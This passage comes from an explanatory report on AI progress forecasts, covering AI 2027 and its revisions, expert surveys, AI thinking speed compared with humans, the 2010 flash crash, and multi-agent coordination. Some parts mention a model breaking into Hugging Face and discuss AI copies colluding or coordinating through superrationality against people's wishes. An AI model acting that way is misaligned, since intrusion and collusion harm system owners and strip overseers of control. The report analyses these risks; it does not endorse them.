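Longer tasks would raise the ceiling without removing the limit that concerns Ord. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, but Ord adds that other systems might still be far better at it, solving much harder problems with much less computing power. Because the horizon is a duration, its growth doesn't by itself shorten the rounds of self-improvement.

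### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

Forecasts that model the research loop need more inputs than those that extend a trend, but they can account for AI speeding up its own development. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, published on 3 April 2025. In its scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that is good at AI research. Its systems fully automate coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The scenario has two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they keep racing.

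Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, 2027 was only their single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. The title is therefore easy to misread as a median forecast. The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Someone who gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, has a median no earlier than 2030, even though 2027 is the most likely year.

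In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on their own numerical predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They had expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, but the best system reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted an AI company would reach that level.

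The 65 per cent figure is rough. It rests on only 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power, so the authors averaged by category. If they had weighted each prediction equally, the mean would have been 75 per cent and the median 84. They had also published a graph of the time horizon with an error in it. Actual progress was 66 per cent as fast as that graph showed, but 104 per cent as fast as their model predicted when they plotted the curve correctly. The speed-up of AI research scored very badly, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was in early 2025, as they explained in an exchange at Second Thoughts.

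They also judged most of the story to be on pace, though the race between American companies was closer than they had imagined. By August they put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent. They also recorded a clear miss on the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

### The revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because new models had continued the fast trend. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary for an automated coder from three years to one.

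In August they added a method based on how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They subtract 1 from that figure, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a twentyfold speed-up for an automated coder. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

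The forecast date depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, and starting from that figure would bring the date forward to September 2027. Starting from a 1.04-fold speed-up would push it back to spring 2030. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because METR found it in a study that probably understated the effect.

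A third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, gave a similar date to the other two. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking and took it as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, however, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

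The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In April, Lifland had not expected even an automated coder, a less demanding milestone, until 2030.

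This is a big change to base on one estimate, which METR itself considers uncertain and outsiders can't check. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn their main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks anyone who changed their mind that much in November should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace.

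Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. This makes them more informative about the technology but harder to score. If companies or governments slow development and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast won't have been tested.

### Asking experts and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would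 agree, before 2100, that AGI existed.

The panel's much-quoted date of 2050 applies only if that happens. The experts' median answers then put the chance at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the median without the condition falls somewhere between the two. (Superforecasters' conditional median was 2047.)

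Panellists were asked to predict what other panellists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting what will be true. The institute had to revise an earlier report after readers found that it had misdescribed the answers to a similarly framed question (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. But when AI Impacts asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, respondents gave even odds by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could be better at every task for 69 years before anyone could automate every job. Such a large gap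 suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, uses more concrete tests. In late July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second question requires a robot to assemble a model car, so a system could do all of a laboratory's research and still not qualify as general AI.

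### Dates for different events

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | All occupations can be fully automated | Even odds by 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
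| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Almost all the forecasts in this table could be true together. An automated coder could arrive in 2028, and most of a panel could still say in 2045 that AI was not good enough or not cheap enough at every office job. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is harder to reconcile with AGI in 2050, but both could happen if self-improvement stays narrow or fades.

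Forecasters also report different statistics. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three in an interview released on 16 November, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026). Three days later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) quoted experts as saying that superintelligence may arrive "as soon as next year". A one-in-three chance is enough to alarm policymakers, but superintelligence is still more likely not to arrive within the year.

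### Errors in both directions

Sceptics can point to a long list of failed forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* grades people's forecasts for that year. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human was mostly false. One programmer offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would produce AGI by the end of the year, but it did not. By AGI he meant a program as good as he was at proving theorems in a proof assistant.

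In mid-2025, the blogger tailwindthinking objected to the scenario's first step, the arrival of superhuman coders, in *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast*. He argued that AI 2027 gave little reason to expect them, except that a company would focus on building them and had a large codebase to train on. Like Lambert, he stressed how much of research depends on judgement, and he saw no path to AI exercising it reliably.

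Some of his supporting evidence has aged badly. He described most laboratories as "quietly flailing" and thought OpenAI had nothing worth calling GPT-5, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. His point about judgement has held up better, because people still run the research at Anthropic. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by another sceptic, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of that year. Whether this proves correct might depend heavily on the definition of "meaningfully", because METR already credits AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration.

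Experts have also underestimated progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80 per cent time horizon any system would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, with more than seven months left in the year. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier wave of the survey, the institute judged that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

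Mathematics may be a more striking case. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. If the chance were the same every year for fifteen years, it would be about 6 per cent a year. In November 2026, about a year after the forecast, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven.

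The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, which Lean can't check. If they do, the result will fit the experts' view that such a result was more likely than not, but it will have come much sooner than they expected. Someone who gave a 60 per cent chance of a solution in 2025 was about a year too early.

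Whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate AI progress seems to depend on what they are forecasting. In a survey about 2025, they expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 per cent, and it reached 81. The same people predicted that the leading AI companies' combined revenue would be only about half of what it was. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overestimating benchmark scores gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. It also points out that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still put human-level AI far in the future, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close it is. Even if these people repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, they would have no reason to bring the date forward.

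Kokotajlo's record is better than most. In 2021 he described how he thought AI would develop over the next five years, and Scott Alexander credits him with getting nearly all of it right in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Two of the errors he lists involve events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025.

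### Whether the singularity has already begun

Altman's remark that we are already in the singularity is a forecast dated to the present. Axios reported that Musk repeated his own version soon afterwards, on the grounds that AI was "already superhuman at many things". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied within days in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They argue that a singularity needs machines that repeatedly improve themselves and that exceed human intelligence, and that today's systems do neither.

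On the first point, they explain that a language model's internal parameters are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. Making a better model takes another training run, with tens of thousands of chips and new data that people have selected. They accept that AI helps by generating training data and writing code, but only within a process that people start.

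AI progress can accelerate even if all of this is true. In the forecasts discussed so far, each model helps build the next, and no model has to rewrite itself while it is running. People also started every training run at Anthropic during the period when METR thinks the company's pace roughly doubled.

Their second point is that human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. People learn continuously through living bodies with needs of their own, whereas a model between prompts is "just a static mathematical object". AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This is a fair criticism of Musk's argument, since even a pocket calculator exceeds people at some tasks. It has less force against forecasts about particular work, because a company deciding whether to replace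 its researchers with AI can compare the results without a theory of intelligence.

Riemer and Peter are nevertheless right to reject Altman's claim if he meant that people could no longer foresee or steer the change, because people were still directing AI research at the time. If he meant only that AI had begun to speed up its own development, METR's report three months later supports the claim, at least for one of his competitors.

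## How much faster AI thinks than people

The forecasts discussed so far are about how quickly AI improves. The singularity argument also depends on how quickly AI systems think, and people who claim that these systems think thousands or millions of times faster than humans tend to conflate four quantities.

Switching speed is how many times a second a transistor or a neuron can change state. Serial speed is the pace of one system, and throughput is the combined output of all its copies. The speed of acting in the world is how soon a decision produces a result, such as a finished experiment or a new power station. A computer can be millions of times faster than a person in switching speed and a few times faster in serial speed, but no faster at physical tasks such as getting concrete to set.

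### Neurons and chips

The classic argument that AI could think faster than people starts from hardware. In *Superintelligence*, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom puts the peak speed of a neuron at about 200 hertz (cycles per second) and that of a modern microprocessor at about 2 gigahertz, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while processors can exchange them at the speed of light.

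Bostrom also described what a very fast mind would experience, in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes at length. He imagined that a computer emulation of a human brain, running 10,000 times faster than the original, could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it would seem to the emulation to fall for several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

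A cup takes just under half a second to fall one metre. At the emulation's speed, the fall would seem to last about 75 minutes, which is still long enough to read the papers. But if the replacement cup came the next day, the emulation would have waited the equivalent of 27 years.

Bostrom assumed the figure of 10,000, so the thought experiment illustrates a huge advantage in serial speed but gives no reason to expect one. Other writers base their reason on hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations to match one neural operation, the transistors would be at least 10,000 times faster.

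This allowance is far too small for today's AI. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 performs 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations per token, and each operation takes many transistors.

The brain makes up for slow neurons by using many at once. Bostrom explains that anything the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in sequence, so it has to do a great deal in parallel at each step. Epoch AI uses a common estimate, which it calls highly uncertain, that matching a human brain would take about 1,000 trillion operations a second. A model that needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token and writes 50 tokens a second performs 5 to 30 trillion operations a second. If these figures are roughly right, the brain does at least 30 times as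 much computing per second as the model, even though its parts are ten million times slower.

Chips also do much of their work in parallel, but a model normally has to finish one token before starting the next, because each token depends on the ones before it. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A 2-gigahertz chip goes through about 38 million cycles in the time the model takes to write one token.

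Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. By that measure, Claude Opus 5 thinks about six times as fast as a person, far less than the factor of ten million. This estimate is rough, because a model's token doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of thinking as a token of human thought. For example, Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need.

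Newer models aren't necessarily faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, measured the older Claude Opus 4.5 at about 50 to 54 tokens a second, depending on which company ran it. Customers can also pay for more speed. Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode that is about 2.5 times as fast as its standard mode, and *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes a mode that produces tokens 1.5 times faster at 2.5 times the price.

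Tokens per second also leave out the time a user spends waiting. At its highest effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes 208 seconds to start its answer because it reasons first, and it averages 19 minutes per task on the tests in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* found that the wait also grows with the amount of text a model has to read first, even with reasoning switched off.

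### Ten bits a second

Another way to compare people with machines is to measure information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whether people are typing, memorising or playing video games. They ran no new experiments. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng didn't believe the figure at first and searched the existing literature for evidence.

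They work out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. In a competition where people study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, a record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, which gives a rate of 11.8 bits a second. The eyes, by comparison, take in over a billion bits a second.

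The figure of about 10 bits a second depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister's own table includes reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and speech at 39. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) helps explain the speech figure, since speech carries about 39 bits a second measured by its sounds but only about 13 measured by its words. "About 10" is therefore right to within a factor of a few, which is accurate enough for Zheng and Meister's comparison with a billion.

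A more serious objection is that the estimate omits most of what the brain does. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister answer a related objection, that people unconsciously absorb vast amounts of visual detail. Kittens raised among vertical stripes developed different brain wiring, but Zheng and Meister calculate that the change reflected only about 2 bits of information about the world. This is a good reply about learning, but it does little to address the continuous muscle control in Sauerbrei's example of walking.

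The estimate also measures choices but leaves out the thinking behind them. A mathematician who spends a year deciding whether a conjecture is true produces one bit. By Zheng and Meister's method, Claude Opus 5 writes English at about 200 bits a second, twenty times the typist's rate, but that doesn't mean it would settle the conjecture twenty times as fast.

Their work is more useful for its account of why people are slow. The senses process a lot at once, but deliberate thought seems to follow one line at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one by one, although examining them all at once would give a player a large advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second. An AI company can do something like this by running 1,000 copies of a model, each on a different move.

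Some people hope to keep up with AI by connecting their brains to computers. Elon Musk has described this as the purpose of his company Neuralink, because fingers are too slow for communicating with machines. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. However, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out, existing estimates of this rate come from people using natural bodies and fixed interfaces. They don't rule out that someone could learn to communicate faster through a new kind of connection, though nobody has shown this.

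### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues' claim that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers is about throughput. They follow Epoch AI's method and divide the number of tokens a company can produce in a day by the number that a researcher's day of work requires. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power for about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat this as one researcher-day. The division gives

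10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. They allow for the number of tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's AI was equivalent to 7 million workers on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It started from 19 trillion tokens a day and converted them into workers in two ways. Dividing by the 240,000 tokens that a person would get through in eight hours at 380 words a minute gives about 80 million workers. Dividing by the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million.

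None of these totals depends on how fast each copy runs, a detail Epoch AI acknowledges it glossed over. Serial speed depends on how many tokens a copy writes each second. At a round 100 tokens per second, one copy finishes a researcher-day in 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, which is almost six times human pace. Producing 10¹³ tokens a day at that speed takes about 1.2 million copies running at once.

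Real systems can be slower than that. The table compares the round figure with the standard speeds of Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that produces 78.1 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

| Speed of one copy | Time per researcher-day | Pace compared with a person | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second (assumed) | 83 minutes | 5.8 times | 1.2 million |
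| 78.1 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 107 minutes | 4.5 times | 1.5 million |
| 52.8 (Claude Opus 5) | 158 minutes | 3.0 times | 2.2 million |

Every row adds up to the same 20 million researchers. At the speed of Claude Opus 5, that total comes from 2.2 million copies, each working three times as fast as a person and for three times as many hours a day, since software doesn't go home after eight. The number of copies therefore contributes far more than their pace. (The pace is three times human here, not six as before, because 500,000 tokens is about twice what a person would get through in a day at 380 words a minute.)

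The pace is much less certain than it looks in the table, because it depends on the same guess about tokens per researcher-day. If a day's research takes 50,000 tokens, the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, a copy running at the speed of Claude Opus 5 finishes it in 16 minutes, 30 times as fast as a person. If it takes 5 million, the copy needs 26 hours and is less than a third as fast as a person. About 2.2 million copies would be running in either case.

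Models differ in how many tokens they need. On its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000, for the same score. At the same number of tokens per second, a model that needs a third of the tokens finishes in a third of the time, so serial speed could rise a lot even if tokens per second never increase.

The 500,000 figure has another weakness. If a benchmark run lasted the full eight hours, the model averaged only about 17 tokens a second and presumably spent much of that time waiting for its code to run. Its pace would then depend on how long the experiments take, which a faster model wouldn't change. The calculation also assumes that a run of that length achieves as much as a top researcher does in a day.

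High serial speed shortens a chain of reasoning that can't be split into parts, but high throughput doesn't. Suppose such a chain would take one researcher a working year of 2,000 hours. At three times human pace and with no breaks, one copy would finish in about 28 days, and the other two million copies couldn't make it any quicker. Bostrom's emulation, at 10,000 times human pace, would need 12 minutes.

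*AI 2027* imagines a company that, in October 2027, runs 330,000 AI researchers, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. Multiplying the two gives about 19 million, close to Chan and colleagues' 20 million. But one of these researchers would finish the year-long chain in about 35 hours. Two forecasts can therefore agree on the size of an AI workforce but differ greatly on how long people would have before it solved a particular problem.

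### The flash crash

Financial markets offer a test of what happens when machines are much faster than people. Trading programs can react in thousandths of a second or less, while an adult takes about 0.2 seconds to make even a simple response to something they see, according to *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain*.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below its previous close, then recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

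At 2.32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs typically hold a contract only briefly, bought many of these contracts and began trading them back and forth with each other. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

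Software at the futures exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, futures prices steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that had moved by at least 60 per cent. How much the single large sale contributed to the crash is still disputed. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that prosecutors linked to the crash.

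These programs did damage because they reacted to one another faster than anyone could work out what was happening. None of them was intelligent in any broad sense, and they need not have been following a common plan. The event lasted about half an hour, and regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation of it.

The five-second pause was far too short for people to investigate and decide what to do. Whoever set up the exchange's software had already decided what should trigger a pause, and the software applied that rule at machine speed. The pause gave other buyers time to return.

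Regulators then made such pauses more common. From June 2010, exchanges stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 regulators began to replace this rule with moving price limits, outside which nobody can trade. Exchanges could already halt the whole market under rules introduced after the 1987 crash, but the fall in May 2010 wasn't large enough to trigger them. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500, and the market fell far enough to trigger 15-minute halts on four days in March 2020.

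On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. The pauses may have added to the confusion they were supposed to reduce, because a fund that holds many companies' shares is hard to price when some of those shares aren't trading.

Markets are also an unusually easy place to stop fast machines. The futures all traded on one exchange, which could shut out every program at once, and a pause of a few seconds cost very little. The programs had no way to trade elsewhere and weren't trying to avoid the pause. (What speed does to human oversight when AI systems are more capable than this is a separate question.)

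### Where the world sets the pace

Trading programs can act as fast as they react because computers can now buy and sell shares just by exchanging messages. Most of what people want from AI takes more than that. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technological progress very much, because it takes time to run scientific experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations.

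Laboratory researchers often have to wait for living things to grow or respond. The American company Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it that December, after trials and the start of mass production. If an AI system had designed the same vaccine instantly, people would have received it at most two days sooner.

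But vaccines usually take many years to develop, so eleven months was already extremely fast. Moderna and its rivals achieved it largely because governments paid for factories in advance and companies overlapped stages of testing they would normally do in sequence. Some of the delay in ordinary vaccine development must therefore come from money and procedure rather than biology. AI could also help by choosing better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, or by replacing some experiments with simulations. But nobody can speed up the months of watching what a vaccine does in people.

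Construction has similar limits. Engineers usually specify concrete by its strength 28 days after pouring. In that time, one copy of Claude Opus 5 running without a break could do about a working year of research by the estimate above, but that research would not make the concrete harden sooner. It might produce a better building plan, or a design that uses less concrete. More workers and machines can build several data centres at once, but each one still takes months or years.

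Legal procedures include deliberate delays. American federal agencies often give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so that people have time to read it and object. For an AI thinking at Bostrom's 10,000 times human speed, 60 days is equivalent to more than 1,600 years. A legislature could shorten the comment period, unlike the time concrete needs to cure, but this would remove some of the protection the delay provides.

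*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes AI that can accelerate research driving a century of technological progress in a few years. Faster thinking alone couldn't do this. By Amdahl's law, if experiments and construction take half the time in a typical project, a century of progress would take fifty years even with instant thought. To fit it into five, people or machines would also have to do the physical work ten times faster or find ways to avoid most of it.

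High serial speed matters most in digital fields, where work is delayed much less by the outside world. Chan and colleagues note that even in computer security, defenders' own organisational procedures can slow them down. A program might find a flaw and write a fix in minutes, but the company that needs the fix might still take weeks to approve and install it.

People can also rebuild parts of the world to suit faster machines. Zheng and Meister observe that roads, bridges and junctions are designed for people, who process 10 bits a second. Once people no longer drive, they expect engineers to redesign this infrastructure for machines that process thousands of bits a second, and they advise people to stay off those roads. Stock exchanges went through this change when they replaced floor traders with computers, which made it possible for a market to fall and recover before most investors noticed.

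## Whether many AI systems could act as one

Two million copies of a model run by one company can do an enormous amount of work, but they act as one only if they coordinate, meaning that they adjust their actions to one another in pursuit of a shared result. Mutual adjustment isn't enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes how two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other in 2011 until both had a biology textbook priced at $24 million. The programs weren't coordinating, because they had no common aim.

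AI systems usually coordinate because a person, or software that a person wrote, has divided a task among them and specified where each should send its result. Agents can also coordinate without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Systems can also behave alike without communicating. If a thousand copies of a model receive the same request, most of them will probably make the same mistake. From outside, this can look like coordination, even though no copy adjusts to any other. Hammond and colleagues explain in a note that two agents' decisions can be correlated because the agents exchanged messages or because both decisions have a common cause. Cutting off agents' messages therefore won't necessarily stop them from acting alike.

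Copies might even coordinate on purpose without exchanging messages. Suppose two agents must each choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, so on the usual analysis both defect. But an agent that knows it is facing a copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably choose as it does. If q is the chance that they choose alike, cooperating earns an average of 3q points and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better whenever q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

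The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Philosophers disagree about whether it is sound, because an agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will do but doesn't cause the copy to do it. The risk to human control depends on whether AI systems reason this way, even if the reasoning is unsound.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to.

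AI systems that acted as one against people's wishes would be colluding, and to do it well they would have to avoid miscoordination and conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI gets better at communicating and predicting what others will do, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse.

### What copies can do that people can't

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups of people cooperate badly. If everyone benefits from a result whether or not they helped, and one person's help makes almost no difference, each person does better by leaving the work to others. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) argues that digital minds could escape this problem. Designers could build them without self-interest, and identical minds with the same goals could cooperate without guarding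 against cheats.

Copies of a model share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and therefore the same dispositions. But they will cooperate only if those dispositions favour a shared result. As Hammond and colleagues point out, two agents that each want to win the same prize have matching preferences but conflicting goals. Teammates who win or lose together share a goal. Present systems take much of their immediate purpose from their instructions, so if one copy of a model bargains for a buyer and another for the seller, their identical weights don't give them a shared goal.

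A copy can also pass on its full working state, which no person can do. A language model's working state consists of the text it has processed so far and some stored calculations, and software can duplicate all of this for another copy of the same model. One agent can thus become ten agents that all start with the same information. Recombining them is harder, because after a day of separate work the ten have different histories, and current agents generally combine their results by writing to one another, which loses detail.

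In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines that AI will overcome this limit. His automated company has a central AI, "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive. It sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn, and the copies exchange internal representations directly instead of words. Patel is writing about future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and he gives his picture a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. He adds in a note that companies might want to keep agents communicating in tokens, because compressing a thought can make it more useful.

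Sotala also expected digital minds to copy skills. Once one mind had mastered a skill, it could give it to all the others as a self-contained module. This requires skills to be stored separately enough to copy. Today's developers can train a model once and install the new weights everywhere, which gives every copy the same new skill almost at once. But a model's weights don't change while it works, so until the developer trains a new version, a copy that learns something during a task can share it with the others only through notes.

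The remaining advantage is that copies need no pay or persuasion. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that evolutionary pressures on computer emulations of human brains, which could be copied easily, would favour "superorganisms". These are groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a later seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software and compared such groups to social insects and to the cells of a body. The economist Robin Hanson summarises the reasoning in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He writes that coordination can bring huge gains, that shared values make it easier, and that a group can implement shared values with little effort.

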